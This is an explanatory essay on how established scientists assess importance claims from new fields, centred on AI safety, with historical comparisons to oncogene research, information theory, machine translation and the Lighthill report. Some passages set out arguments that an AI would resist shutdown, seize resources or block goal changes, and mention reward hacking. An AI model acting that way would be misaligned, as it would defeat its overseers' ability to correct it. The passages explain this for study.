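# How established scientists assess claims that a new AI research field matters

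## What is being judged when a new research field claims importance

Researchers in a new field usually ask for people and money before they have many results to show. They justify the request with an importance claim, which says that a problem deserves more researchers and money than it gets. Unlike a claim that a particular result is true, an importance claim cannot be settled by a single experiment or proof. Established scientists, meaning researchers with a position and a publication record in a recognised discipline, often have to judge the importance claims of fields they do not work in when they advise students, referee grant applications, vote on hires or decide whether to sign a public letter. AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, is a current and fairly well documented case.

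In the mid-2010s, David Krueger, then a master's student at the University of Montreal and now a professor there, disagreed with one of his supervisors about whether to take AI risk seriously. The supervisor was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the basis of current AI). Krueger recalls in *Diary of a doomer: 12 years arguing about AI risk, part 1* that he arrived in 2013 wondering whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction from AI. He found that they mostly had not thought about it. People began to discuss the subject openly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people and would then probably wipe them out. Bengio attributed the press reports to people reading too much science fiction. He played down the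 danger on Radio-Canada, then sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter on AI risk. Krueger answered that he agreed more with "the alarmists". The thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

People can argue for that long partly because they are arguing about different things. The student's question contains at least four: whether the problem is real, whether it is large compared with other problems, whether anyone can do useful work on it now, and whether this researcher is suited to do that work. Krueger's opening message mixed several of them. He wrote that scientists understood very little about the relevant topics, that research should refocus on them, and that political change was an even bigger priority. The objection from Bengio that Krueger remembers best is that whales have bigger brains than humans and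 are not superintelligent, which bears only on whether the problem is real.

### Saying yes to one question and no to the next

Krueger writes in *Diary of a doomer: 12 years arguing about AI risk, part 2* that Bengio had softened by about 2016. Bengio now thought the concern was valid and was glad a few people were thinking about it, but he saw "more pressing problems". He accepted that the problem was real but denied that it was large. The wording is Krueger's paraphrase from memory, and Bengio has since become a leading advocate of work on these risks.

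Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had known of the people worried about AI since about 2005 but kept his distance from them. He explained why in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). Even supposing that a superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone, his reply was "What do you want me to do about it?" In his experience, a science needs experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory, and work on the problem seemed to him to have neither. He granted the size of the danger only for the sake of argument (in 2008 he had written a post called *The Singularity Is Far*), but his objection would apply even if he had believed the danger was that large.

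Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his part in founding deep learning, accepts that there is useful work to do. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called for a lot of basic research now on whether people can stay in control of things more intelligent than themselves. He also wants many of the best young researchers to take up AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words: Geoffrey Hinton reflects on his Nobel Prize win*. When asked about his own mission in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said it was to warn people, and that he was "a bit old" for further research.

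Fit depends less on age than on what a person is good at. Before he took a year's leave to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI, Aaronson had told readers of his blog that recruiting him would take a technical question that somebody could perhaps answer, and on which he had "an unusual angle". He repeated the condition in *OpenAI!* (2022), adding that he had a terrible record of working on topics because he felt he should. So when a scientist turns down a field, an observer cannot tell which of the four questions was the reason.

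Polite responses are just as hard to interpret. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Many of them thought it acceptable for a colleague to pursue speculative research of no clear value, but tolerating such research is different from agreeing that the field should get more people and money.

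Government funders met a version of the same problem in the 1960s. Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote two papers in 1963 and 1964 on choosing between scientific fields. *Criteria for scientific choice I & II*, a set of notes on those papers, describes how he divided the criteria into internal and external ones. Internal criteria come from within the field and include whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are really competent, as quoted in the Physics Today article *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*. External criteria concern why anyone outside the field should want the work done. Readiness is close to the question about useful work, and competence is close to the question about fit, though Weinberg asked about the competence of a whole field. He was ranking fields that the government already supported,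 whereas a field like AI safety has first had to persuade people that its problem exists.

### What AI safety claims

"AI safety" can mean several things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protection from discrimination and bias, while in the California bill SB 1047 it chiefly meant preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A scientist can easily approve of one and dismiss the other. The dispute over importance is mainly about advanced systems that might not behave as their designers intended, and about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of control over humanity's future. A neighbouring community, AI ethics, studies the harms of systems already in use, and the two communities have often been on bad terms.

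Two arguments carry most of the weight.

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. The argument for its importance is that a system pursues the goal it actually has, that nobody knows how to write down everything people care about or train it into a system, and that a more capable system will find more ways to reach its goal at the expense of whatever its designers left out. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory.

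Instrumental convergence is the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. A machine that has been switched off cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, so it has a reason to prevent being switched off. It has similar reasons to gather resources and to stop people from changing its goal.

If both arguments hold, a machine with a slightly wrong goal would also resist correction. Bostrom answers the natural objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are a foolish thing to want with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A harder objection to answer concerns how these arguments picture an advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a sympathetic history, notes that they treat it as a maximiser of expected utility, an agent that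 always picks the action with the best average outcome by its own scale of value. Humans are generally intelligent and do not obviously behave like that. Krueger conceded in his email to the Montreal list that nobody had proved AI systems would seek power by default.

Research on the shut-down button shows that a narrow result can be sound while the field's claim to importance remains unsettled. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on how much value a utility-maximising machine should place on letting its overseers press the button. If the value is too low, the machine resists being shut down, and if it is too high, the machine tries to make them press the button. If the designers set the value so that the machine is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shut-down in all but the best outcomes. A decision theorist with no interest in AI can check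 that reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether anyone will build such machines, or how soon.

### Why outsiders read indirect signs, and which ones

To assess the whole claim, a professor of computer vision would have to forecast machines that do not yet exist, weigh a small or unknown chance of catastrophe against known problems, and read for months outside her specialty. Few professors have the time, and those who do might still not reach an answer. Aaronson's old worry was that without experiments or proofs, researchers cannot tell when their field has gone wrong, so it may develop "cult-like dynamics" in which the leaders decide what matters. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish such a field from one that is simply young.

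So outsiders judge a field by what they can see, and people inside it do the same to some extent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that an ethnography of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted its heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The young Krueger also relied on signs, but he was judging the experts. As a professor, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped to find they had good reasons for their lack of concern. He found very little basis for it. Three signs recur when scientists judge a new field.

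A research agenda is a document that lists the problems a field proposes to solve and the methods it would use. It bears mostly on whether useful work is possible now. The best-known example in AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose five headings *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists:

- negative side effects, or damage a system does on the way to its goal;
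- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with conditions unlike those of training.

A machine learning researcher can see how to start on any of these problems without holding a view about extinction. That makes an agenda useful to an outsider but also a little misleading, since its authors choose what to emphasize. Krueger complained to the Montreal list that the research priorities document behind the open letter conveyed too little urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He then quoted the document's passage on systems that would rationally avoid being shut down, which the critical article had not mentioned.

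Scientists can treat a person's or group's publication record, meaning their papers, venues and citations, as a sign of competence. The record is most persuasive to readers who can judge some of the papers directly, as Aaronson could. Paul Christiano, who helped start OpenAI's safety group, had been his undergraduate student at MIT and his co-author on a paper about quantum money. Aaronson cites Christiano's later theoretical work as one reason he changed his own mind. Few outsiders have a connection like that, so they rely on venues, which help less when researchers post much of their work on the field's own web forums. Even an excellent record is better evidence that able people chose the problem than that more of them should work on it.

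An endorsement is a public statement by a scientist, alone or with others, that a problem or field deserves attention. Its weight depends on whom the audience counts as an expert. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about loss of control in 2013, and Krueger thought this should have ended the claim that no serious researcher was worried. But people in Krueger's deep learning circles dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach they were displacing. Endorsements can also be narrower than they seem. In the opening pages of Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak recommends the book even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments. Organizations can also use a scientist's reputation for their own purposes. Aaronson raised the suspicion that OpenAI had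 hired him only so that it could point to him, and admitted that he could not prove otherwise.

### From a small group to a university subject

Warnings about machines beyond human control date back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published one. Organised work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and later turned to the dangers of an unsafe one. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, so the group had some presence in universities, but it was far from computer science departments. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes close ties in those years to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn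 as key funders. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who says he coined the term "AI safety" in 2010, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that people took the early field for science fiction or pseudoscience.

Within a few years, AI safety acquired the signs of importance that outsiders look for. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that had divided the Montreal group. A research agenda accompanied the letter. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *Concrete Problems* appeared, and a top machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. Much of the early support came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. Recognition still came slowly. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*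 (2021) called the field "nascent" despite its prominent endorsers. The field had regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own.

Language models then gave researchers something to experiment on, which removed what Aaronson saw as the main objection. He acknowledged that respectability mattered too, and that he had waited until he could point to systems such as GPT-3 to justify the topic to critics. He argued that the right time to enter a fringe subject is when one can foresee how it will become mainstream. If many scientists follow that rule, each will be waiting in part for others to enter the field first.

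Most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, but universities now teach the subject and students want it, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The subject has also widened. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how critics pushed AI safety towards governance and the study of whole systems. *Beyond Prompting*, by Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, surveys AI safety curricula around the world and lists risks that include false outputs, bias and attacks through malicious prompts. A department that offers such a course has accepted that AI systems can do harm, but not necessarily that an AI told to make paperclips could destroy humanity.

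### The kinds of evidence, and who gathered them

Research on how scientists judge other people's fields comes partly from outside AI. Philosophers and sociologists have theories about how people assess expertise they lack. Historians can compare what experts said about earlier new fields with what became of those fields. Experimenters have tested how reviewers respond to novel proposals and to famous names. This work helps explain reactions to AI safety, but only by analogy.

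Most of the direct evidence concerns AI safety. It consists of surveys of AI researchers, interviews and reading tests with them, outside reviews of particular agendas, public statements by well-known scientists, and figures on careers and money. People who favour the field gathered much of it. Krueger, whose recollections are the source for the Montreal case, initiated a 2023 statement on extinction risk and thinks that none of the critiques of *Superintelligence* were very good. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, and discloses this in an article criticising the field's insularity. Such people often know the material best and have kept their emails, but they are more likely to have a record of scientists who argued for weeks or later changed their minds than of those who read an abstract and dismissed it.

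## Theories of how scientists judge fields outside their own

Philosophers and sociologists have described how people judge knowledge they cannot check for themselves. They worked from cases such as rival court witnesses, phrenology and cancer genes. None of their main accounts is about AI safety, so any prediction about that field is an extrapolation.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. His novice may have opinions on the subject but does not trust them enough to use them. Scientists judging a colleague in their own discipline have an easier task because they can compare the colleague's opinions with their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A scientist judging a neighbouring field is between these two cases. Aaronson could calibrate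 Christiano on quantum computing, where they had worked together, and then give some weight to Christiano's opinion on alignment. The computer vision researchers Krueger met at conferences could have checked his knowledge of machine learning but not his forecasts.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use, beginning with the experts' own arguments. Much of an expert's case consists of esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, but the novice can still watch the exchange. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes that as a fallible sign that the first knows more. Silent readers of the 66-reply thread in Montreal could have applied this test. However, a novice can see that somebody has answered an objection without knowing whether the answer was any good. An enthusiast who has rehearsed a subject for years will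 have quick replies even if he is wrong.

A novice can count how many other experts take each side, but each additional expert adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. The same condition determines how much several endorsements together should count.

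Outsiders can also use third parties' appraisals, including degrees and professional posts, as evidence of expertise. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered methods and facts they themselves accept. He cites Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which has many credentialed members whose expertise Dawes doubts. The problem is worse in a young field, where the founders certify their own successors. Credentials from an older discipline don't fully solve it, because a chair in computer vision is evidence of skill in computer vision, not necessarily in the new field.

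Information about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI safety, a researcher at an AI company may lose money if people take the danger seriously, while a safety researcher may lose a grant if they do not. Outsiders have more trouble detecting a bias that everybody in a field shares. Goldman warns that a research community competing for money might habitually exaggerate its evidence, "especially to outsiders".

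Alvin Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence novices have for deciding which experts to trust. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Somebody who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have a method that novices lack, and novices can also extend some trust to the people that expert trains. But novices can seldom check the record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. The problem is worse for AI safety because the field's central claim is about human extinction, and an outsider who waits to see whether it happens will have waited too long. Safety researchers do make smaller predictions that anyone can check, for example that a system will find ways to score well without doing its task. Success with those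 is evidence of competence but falls well short of establishing the central claim.

Goldman describes what would justify trust, but actual scientists may not follow it. If they are about as reasonable as he hopes, they should be cautious about arguments concerning machines far in the future, look closely at who benefits, and change their minds when visible events match or contradict the field's forecasts. Aaronson's change of mind loosely fits this account, since it came after language models had given researchers something to test. The account would fail as a description if scientists' opinions of AI safety did not change after a long run of checkable forecasts had clearly succeeded or failed.

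### Organized skepticism and the boundary of science

Scientists who reject a new field say they are being sceptical, and rarely that they are protecting their budgets. They can appeal to a respectable norm. The sociologist Robert Merton named "organized skepticism" as one of four norms of science, along with communism (the sharing of results), universalism and disinterestedness. It obliges scientists to examine a claim critically before they accept it, whoever makes it. Aaronson's demand for experiments or a rigorous theory is a fair application of this norm.

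However, the norm applies to sceptics' own beliefs as well as to newcomers' claims, and it does not specify which to examine first. Krueger's colleagues were confident that there was nothing to worry about, but hardly any of them had subjected that claim to organised scrutiny.

The sociologist Michael Mulkay treated Merton's norms as vocabularies that scientists use to describe themselves, especially to the public and politicians. Thomas Gieryn took up Mulkay's suggestion in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) and examined what scientists gain from describing themselves this way. Scientists also use scepticism among themselves, and *Managing Laboratory Work Through Skepticism* examines how they maintain status orders and social control with it in laboratory meetings.

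Philosophers had long searched for a feature that all sciences have and nothing else has, such as Karl Popper's falsifiability, which means that evidence could refute a theory. Gieryn observed that people separate science from non-science every day in practice. Administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' part in this, in which they attribute selected characteristics to science to mark some other activity as non-science. Jobs, grants and intellectual authority depend on where the line is drawn.

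Scientists can stress different features of science against different opponents. John Tyndall, who lectured for the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public money for science and had two rivals for authority, the Church and the engineers. He presented science as empirical and practically useful when arguing against the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is all of these things.

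Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh used the same technique against phrenologists, who considered themselves scientists. George Combe, the city's best-known phrenologist, held that the brain has a separate organ for each faculty and that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. His critics answered that the theory was too vague to test, that his religious and political aims had corrupted his judgement, and that he appealed to popular audiences instead of experts. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that seemed to contradict one of Combe's hypotheses, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He compared himself to Galileo, whom the experts had also rejected. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and he failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.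 Other researchers later brought some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, into physiological psychology but still excluded Combe.

The anatomists who rejected phrenology had a good deal to lose, including their reputations and an established division of labour in the university, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Showing that the label "pseudoscience" protects someone's position therefore does not show that the label is wrong. Nor does a comparison with Galileo show that a rejected theory is right, since any rejected theorist can make it, including those who are mistaken.

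Critics of early AI safety labelled it science fiction and pseudoscience. Whatever the critic's motive, a listener who accepts either label has no reason to give the subject a workshop, a doctoral student or a grant, so these stay with existing topics. Drawing a boundary around science can also protect scientists' autonomy. Gieryn's example is a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which was responding to officials who wanted to restrict scientific communication to keep technology from the Soviet Union. The panel separated basic university research from its applications when it argued against controls, but blurred the distinction when it reminded legislators what research does for technology. An AI researcher who fears regulation has a comparable reason to call talk of extinction unscientific. Supporters of AI safety also draw a boundary when they present their work as ordinary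 machine learning, which places them inside science but leaves the more speculative members of their community exposed to the critics' labels.

If Gieryn is right, researchers would use the dismissive labels most where safety researchers compete with them for posts and money or call for rules on the researchers' work. The labels would become rarer once AI departments could get the money and students that AI safety attracts. Biologists and physicists have little to lose from AI safety, so if they called it science fiction just as often as AI researchers do, that would count against this explanation. In that case, scientists would probably be reacting to the content of the claims.

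### What a movement needs

Boundary-work explains how scientists exclude a field, while the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross asked how some fields gain acceptance anyway. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005) presents their four propositions about the conditions under which a movement is likely to emerge, gain prestige and become stable. They define a movement as a temporary, organised, collective attempt to change what people in an intellectual field believe or do, against the expectations of many people in that field. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview with Frickel for the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so at least one AI safety organisation knew of the theory while it was trying to build a field.

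According to Frickel and Gross, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints against the main intellectual tendencies of their day. The early history of AI safety doesn't fit this well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who organised much of the early work, were not eminent AI researchers. Russell began to speak out publicly only in 2013, thirteen years after the Singularity Institute opened, so his complaint cannot explain why the movement began, though it may have helped the movement grow. Status also depends on the audience, and Russell had little among Krueger's deep learning colleagues.

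Frickel and Gross argue that access to resources makes success more likely, and they count jobs, equipment, data and prestige as resources along with research funding. This part of their theory fits the field much better. Thiel, Tallinn and later the effective altruists supplied money from outside the universities, so the field could survive for years while small and disreputable, without having to convince ordinary grant panels. This funding may also have slowed the field's acceptance, since researchers who don't need money from a sceptical panel have less reason to learn what would persuade it.

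Movements also do better when they have more places where members can stay in contact with potential recruits. The Future of Humanity Institute was at a famous university but had little contact with computer science students. Krueger reached the Montreal group because he was already a member. Russell's centre at Berkeley and the workshops at machine learning conferences gave safety researchers regular contact with the people they wanted to recruit. On this view, a student is more likely to join because of a supervisor or a nearby seminar than because of a convincing book.

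Finally, success depends on how members frame their ideas to "resonate with the concerns" of people in the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a clear example. The drawback of such framing is that recruits may take up the engineering problems without ever considering the argument about extinction that made the founders care about them.

AI safety thus satisfies three of the propositions well and one of them late. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because Frickel and Gross say only that each condition makes success more likely, and it is easy to find events that fit once you know a field has grown. Muehlhauser describes the propositions as a starting point that came from case studies. Frickel told him that case studies alone reveal little about the broader forces that produce movements, and that later scholars had mostly added to the theory without challenging its basic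 argument. Comparing research areas within AI safety would be a better test. It would count heavily against the theory if an area with generous funding, famous supporters and a seminar in every large department drew few people, while a poor and obscure area with strong results drew many.

Frickel also said in the interview that ideas win when their advocates organise support for them. He considers good ideas necessary but not sufficient, and thinks people are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. His example was climate change, where the deniers organised first and the scientists, who had the data, had to learn to organise in response. An outsider who knows only that a movement has networks, money and a message cannot tell which side of that dispute it is on.

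### Problems that a laboratory can start on

A researcher may be persuaded by a movement but have no practical way to start working in it. Joan Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied what happens when that obstacle disappears. She defines a scientific bandwagon as when large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. Her case was the rush into oncogenes, the genes that, according to a theory of the late 1970s and early 1980s, turn normal cells into cancer cells.

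The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in total funding in 1983, and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. The agency had only created the category in 1983, so some of the growth may come from staff and applicants getting used to a new label. Its total support for genetic manipulation in cancer research rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

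Fujimura attributes the rush into oncogene research to a theory and a set of methods that came as a package. Scientists need what she calls doable problems, ones that their laboratory can handle with its existing staff, equipment and money and that will satisfy an audience in time for the next grant application. One tumour virologist told her that funders would not pay for work if he told them to expect no progress within five years. The oncogene theory gave researchers questions, and they could try to answer them with recombinant DNA techniques, which are used to cut, join and copy pieces of DNA from different organisms.

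The techniques spread because their developers made them routine. By 1982 newcomers could work from a laboratory manual of "recipes", order enzymes by post and get DNA samples for little more than the shipping cost. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA sequences, often described a student new to sequencing who worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months and the rest of the DNA molecule in six more. A few years later machines did much of this work. The theory's supporters also helped the techniques spread. One group got so many requests for its probes, short pieces of DNA that find a particular gene, that a technician worked full-time making and posting them.

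Researchers joined oncogene research because it let them work on human cancer, use exciting new tools at a modest cost, and leave lines of work that had stalled or that others called old-fashioned. Not all of them could assess the field they were joining. A participant at one cell biology conference said that most of the audience was awed by a talk promoting oncogenes and could not evaluate the difficulties in the data. Fujimura judged that by 1984 people were joining mainly because the field was a bandwagon.

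For most of its history, AI safety had theory but no standard methods to go with it. The puzzle of the shut-down button interests decision theorists, but a machine learning group cannot run it as an experiment and submit the results to the next conference. Language models brought shared code and tests that a student can learn in weeks. Fujimura's account predicts that newcomers will gather around the topics with the best tools, whether or not these bear most directly on loss of control. Some critics already suspect that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes from its internal parts, is such a bandwagon. If many ordinary laboratories rushed into a safety problem that had no standard methods, no benchmarks and no prospect of quick papers, that would count heavily against her account.

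The oncogene bandwagon moved researchers from one approach to another within cancer research, whose importance everyone already accepted in the 1970s, whereas the importance of AI safety is itself in dispute. A machine learning group may take up a doable safety problem because it now believes the field matters or because the problem suits its equipment, and the number of new papers would not distinguish between these reasons.

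### Whether fashion is a reason for doubt

Scientists have long used "bandwagon" as a criticism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied it to his own field in 1956. A scientist who hears that AI safety has become fashionable may likewise suspect that the problem is exaggerated.

Let *R* be the claim that the problem is real and *J* the news that many researchers have joined the field. By Bayes' rule, the news should multiply the odds of *R* by P(*J* | *R*) / P(*J* | not *R*), the likelihood of the rush if the problem is real divided by its likelihood if the problem is imaginary. If researchers follow money, tools and one another in either case, the ratio is 1 and the news should change nobody's mind. Popularity is evidence against the problem only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that researchers are more likely to rush to an imaginary problem than to a real one. The oncogene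 case does not support that idea, because although researchers joined for their careers and later because others had joined, cancer was killing patients throughout. The *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* complains that Fujimura's later book discusses how some kinds of cancer research become priorities "without a moral perspective". The complaint is fair in one respect, since knowing how a subject became a priority does not settle whether it should have been one.

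If most newcomers to AI safety joined because it was fashionable, supporters cannot cite the growing number of researchers as proof that the danger is real. Fashion is also a reason to read individual papers more strictly. If many recruits resemble the audience at that cell biology conference and referee one another's work, weak results will pass more easily. Neither point bears on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

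Popularity bears more directly on the importance claim, because that claim is about whether a problem gets as much attention as it deserves. A real and very large problem can already have enough researchers, either overall or in its most fashionable area. An established scientist could therefore have agreed with Krueger in 2013 that far too few people worked on AI risk, and could decline to send a student into a crowded part of the field today without having changed her mind about the danger.

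If social pressure makes today's enthusiasm for AI safety poor evidence that the danger is real, the same reasoning applies to the years when the field was unfashionable. Many researchers then had career reasons to stay away, so their indifference was poor evidence against the danger. The choices of people who went against the pressure are better evidence, because someone who took up the subject when it could damage their career was probably not following the crowd. However, a taste for unpopular causes can also mislead people.

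## Historical cases of expert verdicts on new fields

Established scientists publicly judged several earlier fields long enough ago that readers can now compare their verdicts with what the fields achieved. They range from a founder assessing his own followers to a mathematician who had spent two months reading about artificial intelligence.

### Shannon on information theory

Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, defines a measure of information and gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. By 1956, people were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. In his editorial *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) wrote that the theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He blamed publicity and the theory's links with fashionable subjects such as computing machines and automation.

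Shannon held information theory and its new uses to different standards. The core of the theory is a branch of mathematics, which a reader can check by following the proofs. He wanted researchers to run a wide variety of experiments to test whether a human being ever behaves like an ideal decoder. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and called some early results promising. But he asked newcomers to learn the mathematics first, and his own colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

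Shannon's 1956 editorial on the rush into information theory had no power over grants, and it is hard to know whether it turned anyone away. His opinion of the rush has held up well. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged most of the papers published on the subject through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. The theory has also lasted, and engineers still measure their codes against Shannon's limits. Anyone who dismissed information theory in 1956 because it was fashionable would have been wrong about the field, even though many of its papers deserved to be dismissed.

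### ALPAC on machine translation

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had by then led a review with much more money at stake. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), with Pierce as chairman, to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded machine translation research for about a decade. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the other members were linguists, a psychologist, an AI researcher and two former machine translation researchers disillusioned with its progress. Former researchers like these two know the subject well, but those who left disappointed are not a neutral sample of everyone who has worked on it.

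ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two grounds for government support of research on automatic language processing. The field might be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to save money, improve performance or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the motive for most of the work was practical, so it studied translation as a buyer would. It found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

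Machine translation did badly on cost and quality. An Air Force division spent $36 per thousand Russian words on machine output corrected by human editors, and $33 on outside translators. The government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts preferred its text. Readers of physics papers in unedited machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

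Hutchins finds a major flaw in another of the committee's comparisons. The committee printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. But the 1954 program handled only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate general scientific text, and two of them were still prototypes. Hutchins also thinks the committee's figure of $20 million for government spending over ten years is misleading, and that machine translation research in the United States probably received closer to $12–13 million. He agrees with the committee that the results were poor for the money.

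ALPAC wanted to redirect the money spent on machine translation, and recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translators. Members of another Academy committee feared that readers would take the report as a reason to cut funding for computational linguistics as well, so ALPAC published it with a statement from Pierce asking for $2.5–3 million a year for the field. Substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for some twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The decline had started before the report. Projects at Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and the large Georgetown project had received no funding after 1963. Researchers at the University of Texas continued working on machine translation until 1975.

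Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified, because scientists at two laboratories had chosen machine translations when offered either kind. He still considered the cut timely, since the existing programmes had already achieved most of what was then possible. Researchers revived the field in the 1980s, and people around the world now use free machine translation every day. The committee was right about the machines of 1966 and their immediate prospects. Its statement that it could find no pressing need for machine translation has held up less well, because it had considered only the needs of American scientists and officials who read Russian.

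### Lighthill on artificial intelligence

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, home to one of the two main groups, wanted an expensive American computer, and the group's members were quarrelling. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluids, for an independent opinion. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he gave what he called a "highly personal view" of how the field looked to a lay person after two months.

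He may have been less independent than he seemed. According to *What is science for?*, a historical study of the report, the council steered him at the outset. The study also traces his criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. That belief made him unlikely to favour people who wanted to understand intelligence in general.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories and judged each by a different standard:

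- **Category A, advanced automation,** included reading print, recognising speech and proving theorems by machine. It had to compete with conventional engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that performed better than human pilots.
- **Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system,** had to help psychologists and neurobiologists explain their data.
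- **Category B** stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines and programs that mimic human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job. Its main justification was what it contributed to A and C.

He found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and failure in B. Because B had failed to connect A and C, he argued that there was no single field of AI to support. He expected A to become part of engineering and C to become part of biology.

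Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying sequences of *r* steps, with *n* choices at each step, faces *n*^*r* sequences. Ten choices at each of ten steps make ten billion. With ten choices per step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, so faster machines help very little. Programmers narrowed the search with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where to look, but Lighthill pointed out that these came from people. The best chess programs looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions with a formula built from human experience, and played like good club amateurs. He concluded that the intelligence came from the programmers and that a general-purpose program was as remote as ever.

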